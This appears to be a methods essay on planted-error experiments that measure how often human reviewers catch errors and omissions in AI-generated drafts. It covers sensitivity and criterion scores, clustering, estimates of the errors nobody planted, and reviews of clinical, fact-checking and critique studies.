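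The experts in Dong and colleagues' study had a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.13 and a $c$ of about 0.72. They could partly tell the planted ratings from the correct ones but needed fairly strong grounds to disagree.

The same arithmetic can show that a high hit rate reflects only a moderate ability to detect errors. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), untrained people checked matches made by face-recognition software. At the strictest software setting, they caught about 80% of the false matches, with a $d'$ of about 1. Under the standard model, those figures imply they also rejected roughly 44% of the genuine matches.

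*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows why researchers need $c$ as well as $d'$. Its 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with no help and some with AI output that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy and $d'$ did not differ detectably between the groups. But $c$ was 0.19 to 0.34 lower in all three groups that received a recommendation than in the unaided group, meaning they needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Researchers measuring only accuracy would have concluded that the AI had no effect.

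Researchers define a hit differently. Benk and Miller count finding a theme that is present. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the task as telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and gives a negative $c$ to people who tend to accept what the AI suggests. When the task is to find errors, a negative $c$ means that the person tends to object. Anyone comparing $c$ across papers has to check what each paper counts as a hit, or they may mistake a tendency to accept AI suggestions for caution.

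### Why four errors cannot score one person

The formulas don't give finite scores when a reviewer catches none of the errors or all of them, because $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual remedy, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. The table shows the running example with this rule applied and corrected errors counted as hits.

| Invented example | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
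|---|---|---|
| Planted errors corrected | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Adjusted hit rate, $H$ | 2.5 / 5 = 0.50 | 0.5 / 5 = 0.10 |
| True claims spoiled | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Adjusted false-alarm rate, $F$ | 1.5 / 17 = 0.088 | 0.5 / 17 = 0.029 |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 1.35 | 0.61 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.68 | 1.59 |

B caught no errors and still gets a $d'$ of 0.61, more than half the score of Dong and colleagues' experts. The whole score comes from the adjustment, because adding half a hit to a total of 4 raises the rate far more than adding half a false alarm to a total of 16. If the draft had contained equal numbers of true and false claims, B's score would have been zero. A longer draft with the same proportions hardly helps. With 40 errors and 160 true claims, a reviewer who changes no facts still scores about 0.49.

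Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared the log-linear rule with a common alternative, which replaces a rate of zero with $1/(2N)$ and leaves non-extreme rates unchanged. In simulations of 20 to 400 trials, the log-linear rule was usually less biased and always underestimated the true $d'$. It can also overestimate, as it does for B, because someone who never checks a fact has a true sensitivity of zero. Under the alternative rule, A would score 1.53 and B 0.71, so both reviewers would seem to improve although neither did anything differently. Chen, Daly and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d'*, found in further simulations that the number of trials and task difficulty can also distort the estimate.

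Luck is a larger problem than the choice of rule. A's $d'$ would have been 1.88 with one more error corrected and 0.83 with one fewer. A reviewer who catches half of such errors in the long run will catch exactly two out of four only 37.5% of the time. About 6% of the time, that reviewer will catch none and look just like B.

Fan and Chang's results suggest how many errors a test would need to score individuals. Their 12-error test had a reliability (KR-20) of 0.619, meaning that roughly 62% of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between students and the rest was chance. A standard formula relating reliability to test length predicts a reliability of about 0.35 for four errors of similar quality. The test would need about 30 such errors to reach 0.8, a common minimum for comparing individuals. Fan and Chang had four errors of each type and treated their results by type as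 exploratory, because "four binary items cannot support a confirmatory claim".

Groups can still be compared with four errors per person, because luck averages out over many reviewers. But the adjustment gives every reviewer who changes nothing the same $d'$ of 0.61, and averaging doesn't remove that bias. Researchers should therefore avoid averaging $d'$ values calculated for each person.

The usual formula for $d'$ assumes that suspicion varies equally for true and false claims. This seems doubtful for planted errors, since some are glaring and others nearly invisible. *Reject common measures like d′ and Corrected Recognition, embrace da* simulated experiments in which two groups differed only in their criterion. When the formula's assumptions failed, $d'$ often showed a difference in sensitivity that did not exist, and these false findings became more common as the number of trials grew.

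If reviewers rate how sure they are that each claim is wrong, researchers can use a measure called $d_a$, which allows the spread of suspicion to differ between true and false claims. They can also report how often a false claim looks more suspicious than a true one. Dong and colleagues asked for agreement on a five-point scale and found that a planted rating received less agreement than a correct one 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But rating every claim makes people attend to every claim, so ratings are better suited to testing skill than to testing ordinary reliance.

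### Errors cluster within people and documents

A study that gives 100 participants three planted errors each produces 300 observations, but they are not independent. Someone who catches one error is more likely to catch the next, because people differ in how carefully they read. In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, readers underlined language errors in two texts that contained roughly 100. One reader found a single error and another found 92. Readers also underlined between 0 and 108 correct words by mistake.

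The design effect shows how much information this costs:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of observations per person, and $\rho$ (rho) measures how alike one person's results are. $\rho$ is 0 if two results from the same person are no more alike than results from different people, and 1 if each person catches either everything or nothing. Dividing the total number of observations by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative.

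Suppose that $\rho$ is 0.2. If 100 people read three errors each, the design effect is 1.4, so the 300 observations are equivalent to about 214 independent ones. If ten people read 30 errors each, the design effect rises to 6.8, and the 300 observations are equivalent to only about 44. For a detection rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points in the first study and 15 in the second. An analyst who ignored the clustering would report 6 points for both.

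Results also cluster by error. If everyone reads the same three errors and one is very hard, most people miss it, and adding readers does not make the three errors more typical of errors in general. Here $m$ is 100, the number of people who read each error. With a $\rho$ of only 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 300 observations are equivalent to about 28 independent ones for predicting how people would do on other errors. Results for two errors in the same document may also be correlated, because a dull or badly organised report makes both harder to catch.

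Researchers differ in how they handle results that are related to each other. Alharbi accounted for similarity among results for the same error, while Dong and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole videos. Fan and Chang's students came from intact classes, but the dataset did not record which class each student was in, so Fan and Chang acknowledge that their standard errors may be too small.

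A mixed-effects model can handle people and errors together. Samara (2026), in *Signal detection theory with multilevel models for dyadic judgments*, sets one out for speed dating, where each person judges several partners and several people judge each partner. Reviewers and claims have the same structure:

$$\Pr(\text{reviewer } i \text{ flags claim } j) = \Phi(\alpha + \beta x_{ij} + u_i + w_i x_{ij} + v_j)$$

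The function $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$ and turns a score back into a probability. The variable $x_{ij}$ is 1 if reviewer $i$ saw a false version of claim $j$ and 0 if the reviewer saw a true one. For a typical reviewer and claim, $\beta$ equals $d'$ and $-(\alpha + \beta/2)$ equals $c$. The terms $u_i$ and $w_i$ let reviewers differ in how often they flag claims and how well they tell false from true, and $v_j$ lets claims differ in how often they attract flags, whether or not they are false. If reviewers read several documents, researchers can add a term for each document.

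The model uses every judgement, so there is no need to add half a hit to B's score. It pulls a person's estimate towards the group average when that person supplies little data. A and B would end up closer together than their separate scores suggest, which is sensible with four errors each. But the model cannot make up for a study with very few errors, because it would have almost no data for estimating how much errors vary.

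### Estimating the errors nobody planted

If researchers leave the model's own errors in the draft, they can estimate how many there are with Harlan Mills's formula for software bugs, $\hat{N} = n \times S/s$. Suppose they plant $S = 6$ errors, and reviewers find $s = 4$ of them along with $n = 10$ of the model's own. The model's estimated total is then $10 \times 6/4 = 15$ errors, so about five remain undetected. Someone has to check each of the ten against the sources first, because false alarms would inflate the estimate.

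With only six planted errors, the estimate of natural errors is very uncertain. It would be 12 if reviewers had found five of the six, and 20 if they had found three. Finding four is compatible with a true detection rate from about 22% to 96%, which implies about 10 to 45 natural errors.

The formula's assumption that planted and natural errors are equally easy to find is also doubtful. In Dong and colleagues' study, every planted rating differed from the AI's original by at least two points on a five-point scale, while only 8% of the AI's own ratings were that far from the reference rating. Experts caught 29% of the planted ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so they would probably have missed most of the AI's smaller natural errors.

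If natural errors are harder to find than planted ones, the formula underestimates how many remain. Teo and colleagues' AI reviewer found 41% of planted errors but only 26% of natural ones. If human reviewers' detection rates differed by the same ratio, the estimated number of natural errors would rise from 15 to about 24, and the number still in the draft from five to 14.

Some natural errors are also easier to find than others. In the grammar study, readers found 71% of the errors in sentence structure but only 33% of the spelling errors, though the types also differed in where they appeared. Researchers can allow for this by estimating each kind of error separately. Suppose three of the six planted errors were wrong numbers, and reviewers found all three along with six natural wrong numbers. The other three overstated certainty, and reviewers found one of them along with four natural overstatements.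 The estimates are then 6 wrong numbers and 12 overstatements, or 18 natural errors in total. The pooled formula gives 15 because it applies the same detection rate to both kinds. However, each separate estimate rests on only three planted errors, so it is even less certain than the pooled one.

Researchers can directly test the assumption that reviewers catch planted and natural errors at the same rate by paying experts to check every claim in a sample of drafts against the sources. They can then compare how often ordinary reviewers catch the natural errors the experts listed with how often they catch planted ones. If reviewers catch 67% of the planted errors and 40% of the natural ones, the estimate for similar drafts should use 40%. For example, if reviewers find ten natural errors, the estimated total is 25.

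Researchers would have to repeat this test when the model changes. In the face-recognition study, stricter settings left fewer false matches, but people found the remaining ones harder to catch. Detection also differed between algorithms with similar error rates. If language models follow the same pattern, a better model will make fewer errors, but they will be harder to find. Planted errors copied from an older model will then make reviewers seem better at catching the new model's errors than they are.

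## What planted-error experiments have found

The experiment closest to everyday drafting is a primary care simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. It involved 20 doctors from 13 clinical sites, all in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's digest for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, each doctor edited AI draft replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project doesn't say whether the researchers wrote these errors or chose drafts in which the model had made them. Either way, the researchers knew where the errors were, so they could check whether each doctor's edits had removed them.

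The doctors missed 66.6% of the erroneous drafts on average, and only one doctor fixed all four. The errors in the four drafts must have been almost equally hard to catch, because at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each one, which accounts for 52 of the about 53 misses implied by the average. The one perfect score could be chance rather than exceptional skill. If every doctor had a one-in-three chance of fixing each draft, there would be a 22% chance that at least one of the 20 fixed all four.

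Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, 95% that they were helpful and 75% that they were safe to use. Only 70% agreed that they were accurate, so at least four doctors called the drafts trustworthy without calling them accurate. These ratings are more reasonable than the miss rate suggests, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained none of the planted errors, so a doctor could correctly judge the drafts to be mostly good and still send a patient a harmful one.

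The estimate is rough because 20 doctors with four erroneous drafts each had only 80 chances to catch an error. If each doctor's results were as correlated as in the earlier example ($\rho$ = 0.2), the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Even at the favourable end of that range, doctors would still miss more than half of the erroneous drafts.

It is unclear how well the figure applies to a real clinic. With errors in 22% of drafts, the doctors may have been more alert than they would be if errors were rare. But they also knew that no patient would read the replies, which may have made them less careful. A miss rate also doesn't count false alarms, so it can't show whether the doctors who fixed more errors also wrongly changed more of the correct advice.

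### Why a low error count does not show that readers caught the errors

A radiology pilot from the year before looks more reassuring. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest CT scans. Each reader started half the reports from an AI draft and the other half from a standard template that describes a normal scan. GPT-4 produced the drafts by adding the findings from the original reports to the template. The researchers also used GPT-4 to put one to three errors into half of the drafts, such as a false finding or the omission of a real one.

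An experienced radiologist then counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports. The average was 0.27 per report with AI drafts and 0.38 with the template, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median time per report was 435 seconds with AI drafts and 573 with the template. Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may save time without making reports less accurate, even when some drafts contain errors.

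The study didn't measure whether the readers caught the planted errors. The radiologist counted every significant error in the final report, whatever its origin. An average of 0.27 errors per report over 30 reports is about eight errors, which could all be planted errors that the readers left in or all be the readers' own mistakes.

About 15 of the 30 reports began from a draft with planted errors, so the readers met between 15 and 45 of them. Only about eight significant errors of any kind remained, so most or all of the planted errors were either gone from the signed reports or not counted. Some may have been too minor to count as clinically significant, and the checking radiologist may have overlooked others. Calculating a detection rate would require checking the signed report for each planted error.

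The comparison with the template is also hard to interpret because the template is itself a draft with errors in it. For a patient with fluid around the lungs, the template's line "No pleural effusion" is false until the reader changes it, while an AI draft would usually mention the fluid already. Suppose that readers who start from the template forget to add 11 findings, while readers who start from AI drafts forget only two but leave in six planted errors. The totals would be 11 and eight errors, close to what the study found, even though those using AI drafts had missed many of the planted errors.

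The reporting software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the drafts, whether or not it was correct. The highlighting would immediately draw a reader's attention to an invented nodule, but if the draft had left out a real one, the reader would see only unmarked text saying that the lungs were clear. Readers may therefore have caught far more invented findings than omissions, and a single total for both would not show this difference.

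The study had only three readers, so it could also have missed a real loss of accuracy. If the reports are treated as independent, a rough 95% range for the difference runs from 0.45 fewer errors per report with AI drafts to 0.23 more. The upper end would be a serious increase from 0.38. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a company that makes AI for radiology. The study is useful mainly as early evidence about speed, although one reader's average time went up.

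### Wrong advice on a diagnosis

An error in a draft stays there unless someone removes it, but when a doctor asks a chatbot for a diagnosis and then writes an answer, the chatbot's error gets in only if the doctor includes it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of doctors' reliance on AI recommendations, run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases, and the other half to receive recommendations without those errors. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM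 Clinician.

Three doctors who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Outcome | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

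These averages cover all six cases, but the advice was wrong in only three. If the doctors given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the remaining three cases, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors.

The researchers conclude that flawed advice made the doctors' diagnoses worse by inducing automation bias. That goes a little further than the design allows, because every doctor had access to AI advice. Part of the gap between the groups may come from the benefit the control group got from good advice. If unaided doctors would have been right in 85% of the three cases, bad advice caused most of the gap. If they would have been right in only 62%, bad advice did no harm overall, and the gap came from the lack of good advice. The trial also can't show whether the AI course reduced reliance, since every doctor had taken it. It does show that the quality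 of the advice still had a large effect after 20 hours of training.

The scores also don't measure whether doctors noticed the errors. A doctor who saw that ChatGPT's diagnosis was wrong but couldn't think of the right one could lose marks, just like a doctor who believed it. When editing a draft message to a patient, a doctor who notices a false sentence can often correct the message by deleting it. The trial is therefore more like the older experiments with a single recommendation than like editing a draft, and its 14 points cannot be read as the share of errors doctors missed.

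### Questions that make reviewers stop and think

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think before they can continue, as ways to reduce over-reliance on AI. The task was to replace high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people given a forcing function over-relied on it less than people who saw only the suggestion and an explanation, but they still did worse on those items than people who had no AI. Across all items, whether the AI was right or wrong, forcing functions and explanations alone led to similar results.

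That task presented one suggestion at a time. A Microsoft Research experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to longer AI texts. Its 214 participants, recruited online in Britain and the United States, each reviewed AI work on five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or reorganising the minutes of a city council. For each task, GPT-4o had written a step-by-step plan and a draft that followed it. The plans for three of the tasks each contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One plan had a flawed step, another lacked an essential step, and the third included irrelevant steps.

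Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their group's task, then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to choose a step of the plan and identify what the AI had assumed in it. Another had to choose the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". The researchers compared the written feedback with the planted errors and counted accepting faulty work as over-reliance.

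| Group | Participants | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Asked about the plan's assumptions | 45 | Lowest |
| Asked both questions | 59 | In between |
| Asked no question | 60 | In between |
| Asked "what if" a step changed | 50 | Highest |

Only the difference between the assumptions group and the "what if" group was statistically significant. The reported effect size (a Cramér's V of 0.19) corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless almost everyone or almost no one over-relied. The assumptions question did not do significantly better than asking nothing, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it as reducing over-reliance. The firmer finding is that it worked better than the "what if" question.

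The researchers suggest that finding the assumptions in a plan is easier than working out the consequences of a hypothetical change. One of the 12 people they interviewed separately had skimmed the draft analysis of product reviews and felt unsure where to begin. The question about assumptions led this person back to a step of the plan where the AI seemed to rely on information that the source didn't contain. Another interviewee said that the "what if" question interrupted their thinking. In the main experiment, participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce over-reliance, so choosing a version by those ratings would have been a mistake.

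The main test treated each person's three answers about faulty work as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A further analysis, which allowed for differences between people, gave the reverse of the main result, with the assumptions group's accuracy the lowest of the four at 33% and the "what if" group's the highest at 58%. The most likely explanation is that these figures are error rates mislabeled as accuracy, because they would then rank the groups in the same order as the main result. Until someone confirms this, the analysis is weak support for the finding.

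The planted errors also differed from errors such as a false casualty figure or an invented source. An irrelevant step in a plan, for example, makes the work worse without making any claim false. Each kind of error appeared in only one task, so the study can't separate the error's effect from the task's. Participants gave feedback on the draft instead of editing it, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. They may have looked harder for faults than someone who just wants to finish a report.

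### Full sources, retrieved passages and AI explanations

Reviewers checking a claim need something to check it against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared three kinds of support for this task. In their study, 162 members of the public in the United States each marked 15 facts as correct or incorrect. An AI had extracted the facts from three articles about threatened animals. They included where a study took place, what technology it used and what it found.

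The researchers first ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS:20b on the articles, and one author checked its 15 answers and found them all accurate. To plant errors, they then asked the same model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited these to match the correct ones in form and level of detail. For example, one wrong answer gave a study's location as Alberta instead of Scotland. On average, 30% of the answers that participants saw were wrong.

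One group could open the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording was closest to the question and the AI's answer, and the last group saw an AI-written explanation of the answer. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only about 70% were right.

These two results are enough to calculate the detection rate. Accepting a true answer adds to both accuracy and acceptance, whereas rejecting a false one adds only to accuracy. With 30% of the answers false,

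$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.6}$$

The last four rows of the table come from this calculation and the reported averages.

| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate | 74% | 81% | 41% |
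| False-alarm rate | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Sensitivity, $d'$ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Criterion, $c$ | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

People who saw explanations missed well over half of the false answers, about twice as many as people who had the full article. Their overall accuracy stayed high because they rejected hardly any true answers, and true answers were more common. The two groups barely differed in sensitivity, the ability to tell true answers from false ones. The explanations seem mainly to have made people less willing to reject any answer, true or false.

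The researchers had instructed the model to justify every answer, including the false ones. Sometimes it explained why the answer was wrong instead, and they left these explanations in. Some of the 41% may therefore come from participants who simply followed an explanation that pointed out the error. Participants had also been told that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, so they had reason to believe they were reading an independent check, even though most of the explanations were written to defend the answer. The experiment is good evidence against one-sided explanations, but an AI that was free to disagree might have helped.

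The passages saved time without that drawback, although they produced nearly twice as many false alarms as the full article. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected answers the passages didn't fully support. A single paragraph can confirm that a study took place in Scotland, but a list of all the threats to a species may draw on paragraphs that the search did not retrieve. In an exploratory analysis, people judged such lists and summaries significantly more accurately with the full article than with explanations, and somewhat more accurately than with passages, though the second difference could be chance. For short facts, the kind of support made no detectable difference to accuracy.

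People who reported more trust in the AI accepted more of its answers, with a correlation of 0.57, which is a partial exception to the weak link between trust and behaviour described earlier. However, they rated their trust after the task, so accepting many answers may have led them to conclude that the AI was reliable.

Even the 74% for the full article is probably higher than it would be at work. Participants had to give a verdict on every answer, so they couldn't simply leave one unread. The researchers also excluded work in which people had not opened the supporting material often enough, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to open it enough. These exclusions make sense in a comparison of support tools, but they remove the people who would rely most on the AI. Professional data checkers, however, might be more careful than online volunteers working for about 17 minutes.

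### Critiques of misleading summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write criticisms of summaries. They also paid people to write summaries with a deliberate flaw that would be hard to notice. Other people, who had not seen the source passage before, then listed as many faults in each summary as they could. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time without help, and 45% of the time when they also saw eight criticisms written by the model.

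The standard error on each figure is 5 points, so the true improvement could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 32 points. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had the model's help and 73% when they did not, so the improvement did not come just from reviewers copying everything the model offered. But reviewers with help listed more criticisms, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. A newsroom or an intelligence agency would have to spend time on each invalid criticism.

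The machine criticisms were also AI text that reviewers could over-rely on. Reviewers edited only about 15% of the ones they used. They may have read the rest carefully and agreed with them, so the edit rate doesn't show how often they checked a criticism against the passage before adopting it.

Reviewers in this experiment knew that their job was to find faults, but when they worked alone they still missed nearly three-quarters of the intended flaws, partly because the instructions told them to read only as much of the passage as they needed. The flaws were also written by people trying to mislead, and may have been subtler than a model's ordinary mistakes. The experiment shows that criticism can improve detection, but the model that wrote the criticisms is now several generations old, so the 18-point gain is weak evidence of what a current model would achieve.

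### Why the rates cannot be pooled

It would be convenient to combine these studies into one figure for how many AI errors people catch. Their results count different things.

| Task | Reviewers | How common the errors were | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing replies to patients | 20 primary care doctors | 4 of 18 drafts | Erroneous drafts not put right | 66.6% |
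| Editing CT reports | 3 radiology readers | Half of the AI drafts | All significant errors in each signed report | 0.27 with drafts, 0.38 with a template |
| Diagnosing written cases | 44 AI-trained doctors | 3 of 6 cases | Quality of diagnostic reasoning | 73.3% with flawed advice, 84.9% without errors |
| Judging plans and drafts | 214 online participants | 3 of 5 tasks | Faulty work accepted | Lowest after the question about assumptions |
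| Checking extracted facts | 162 online participants | 30% of answers | False answers rejected | 41% to 81%, depending on support |
| Criticising misleading summaries | People hired by OpenAI | Every misleading summary | Intended flaw found | 27% alone, 45% with machine criticism |

The CT study and the diagnosis trial don't provide a detection rate, and even the two figures that look most similar shouldn't be averaged. The doctors corrected about 33% of the erroneous replies, and people with the full article rejected about 74% of the false answers. The simple average is 54%. Weighting by the number of chances to catch an error, 80 for the doctors and about 243 for the online participants, gives 64%. The average depends on an arbitrary choice of weights, and neither result describes either group.

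The volunteers and doctors also did different tasks, so the gap between 33% and 74% doesn't show that online volunteers check AI text better than doctors do. The volunteers had to mark each short answer right or wrong, using an article that showed which it was. The doctors had to notice a problem somewhere in a whole reply, without anyone pointing to a particular sentence, and then fix it. If the groups had swapped tasks, the doctors might have had the higher figure.

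The studies are also harder to compare because their error rates differed, from 22% of the patient replies to all of OpenAI's misleading summaries. People tend to look less carefully when errors are rare, so participants' alertness probably differed between studies. The kinds of error differed too, and some are much harder to catch than others.

Statistical methods can combine studies whose true results differ, but the studies must report the same outcome, such as the percentage of false claims that remain after editing. Only the patient-message study comes close to reporting that percentage.

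Comparisons within a single study are safer because the groups faced the same task and the same errors. Participants who saw a one-sided defence of an answer caught far fewer errors than those who had the source, and OpenAI's reviewers caught more when they saw criticism. These results suggest that an AI helper's instructions matter at least as much as whether a reviewer has one. But the two experiments used different texts, errors and models, so they can't show how much better a critique is than a defence. To test that, a study would need to give reviewers the same drafts with the same planted errors and randomly assign them to see a defence of each claim, a critique of it, or only the source.

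## Testing whether reviewers notice what a summary leaves out

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) that missing information leaves no passage in the summary to inspect. In the earlier example, the situation report leaves out the closure of the only bridge into a town. A reviewer will notice the omission only by checking the source file for what the report left out, or by already knowing that the report should mention the bridge.

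Omissions are also common. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of feedback on AI summaries of patient records and reported missing information more often than invented content. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts as 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. The 46 include only omissions the physicians noticed, so the true number may be higher.

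There is little evidence on whether people miss omissions more often than false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors who edited replies to patients in Biro and colleagues' study caught both at about the same rate, roughly a quarter to a third. That comparison rests on only four erroneous drafts. The doctors also had no source document, so they had to rely on their own knowledge to catch either kind of error. A source document should make false statements easier to catch, but it might not help with omissions.

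Fox and colleagues found that an AI model was worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content in notes of medical consultations. They tested eight ways of asking the model to check notes against the transcripts, and compared its scores for each flawed note and for an otherwise identical complete one. When the flaw was added or altered content, the model ranked the pair correctly 79% to 94% of the time, depending on the design. When it was an omission, the figure was 50% to 63%, and guessing would give 50%. The model did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Researchers who want to confirm that a summary is complete should therefore check it fact by fact, whether they use people or an AI model.

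### How to plant an omission

First, two or more experts separately read the source file, list the points a good summary must contain, and weight each one, for example by whether leaving it out would change a decision. The researchers then choose a point that every expert considered essential.

The experts need written rules for the weights. Fox and colleagues had pairs of AI models grade the importance of details from consultations. Without a written guide, the pairs' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a guide, kappa was 0.66, although the models and details also differed between the two tests.

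The person who plants the errors shouldn't set the weights alone. In *RadMatch* (2026), the designers meant every error they put into radiology reports to be clinically significant, but radiologists who did not know the plan graded 71% of the invented findings as insignificant. Those were additions, but a designer could just as easily overrate an omission.

An existing human summary may be incomplete, so it can't replace the list. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every one differed materially from its transcript. The notes averaged about 11 such discrepancies each in one collection and 7 in the other, and missing facts were the largest group in the one collection they broke down by type.

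Past summaries can still help with the list. Lin and colleagues trained a model on hospital records to predict which sentences clinicians would include in a summary, then searched AI summaries for likely sentences that were missing. Two clinicians reviewed the ten strongest candidates for each summary in 25 cases, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten, compared with 3.3 when an LLM judged importance instead. An intelligence agency could use its archive in the same way to suggest points to its experts. However, the model would also learn past analysts' habits, so if they seldom recorded dissenting views, it would rate those views as unimportant.

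Next, the researchers remove every mention of the chosen point, which is difficult. In Fox and colleagues' notes, 32% of the facts appeared more than once, and a panel of AI models rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because some trace of it remained or the note no longer read naturally. In the situation report, a later line about aid trucks "using the northern track while the bridge is shut" would still reveal the closure.

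The researchers then smooth the text around the omission. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) includes this step in its instructions for planting omissions, which require the report to read naturally and coherently after the removal. If the removal leaves a paragraph noticeably short, the researchers can add a minor true detail from the file. The control summary is the same text with the essential point still in it, and the researchers randomly assign each reviewer to one of the two versions.

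### Caveats, minority views and weak sources

A summary can keep all the main facts and still mislead by dropping what qualified them. The table shows invented examples.

| What the draft loses | Source file | Draft after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| An essential fact | The only bridge into the town has closed. | No mention of the bridge |
| A caveat | A satellite image shows tanks near the border, but it is nine days old. | A satellite image shows tanks near the border. |
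| A minority view | Four of the six observers called the vote fair. Two saw ballot boxes arrive already full. | Four observers called the vote fair. |
| A source limitation | A hospital director who had not visited the site said that 30 people had died. | A hospital director said that 30 people had died. |
| A negative finding | Patrols found no new trenches. | No mention of trenches |

These omissions differ from planted false statements because everything left in the right-hand column is true. Cutting "may" from "the fire may have been deliberate" makes the sentence false, so that edit counts as overstated certainty. Karkehabadi and colleagues built 80 pairs of summaries that differed by one such omission. The shorter version left out a qualification in 24 pairs and the reason for a decision in another 24.

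AI tools often drop negative findings, which are easy to overlook when choosing what to remove from a test summary. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* lists normal findings among the content that scribes most often left out, along with patients' social circumstances and reported symptoms.

Researchers should report the kinds of omission separately because some leave the reviewer a clue. A reviewer who checks the sentence about the tanks will open the right page and may see how old the image is, but no sentence in the draft leads to the page about the bridge.

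### Three ways to score an omission

The most direct score is the correction rate for omissions, which is the share of reviewers who put the missing point back. Its main weakness is that reviewers can restore the point from memory. A reviewer who heard about the bridge closure on the news can add it without opening the file, and the finished text looks the same as if they had checked.

A third group that edits the flawed draft without the source file can show how often this happens. If $m$ is the share of that group who restore the point, and $R$ is the share who restore it when they have the file, then the share $r$ of the remaining reviewers who found it in the file is

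$$r = \frac{R - m}{1 - m}$$

If 30% of reviewers restore the point with the file and 10% restore it without the file, $r$ is about 22%. This assumes that people who know the point from memory add it equally often in both groups, although some without the file may hesitate to add a fact they can't check.

Some reviewers may find the missing point and decide that it doesn't belong. The control group helps estimate how many, because reviewers who delete the bridge from the complete summary evidently think the report can do without it. If 15% delete it, a restoration rate of 100% was never likely. The share who would leave it out is probably higher than 15%, since adding a sentence takes more effort than keeping one.

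Researchers can also record whether the reviewer opened the source at the relevant place. Software can log this if the file consists of separate short documents. But a reviewer can open a page without reading it, or open it to check something else, so researchers need to know how often the control group opened the same page. A reviewer who read the whole file before seeing the draft may also restore the missing point without reopening the source.

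The log is most useful when read alongside the restoration count. If 40 of 100 reviewers open the page about the bridge and 25 of them restore the closure, then 60 never opened the page and 15 opened it but left the closure out. A clearer draft or a better search tool might help the 60, while the 15 may need to know what the report is for.

A later judgement can show whether the omission mattered. After the reviewers submit their reports and the file closes, researchers ask them whether an aid convoy could reach the town by road the next day. Asking earlier would prompt them to go back and check the roads. If 70% of those who got the flawed draft say yes, compared with 15% of the control group, the omission misled many of them.

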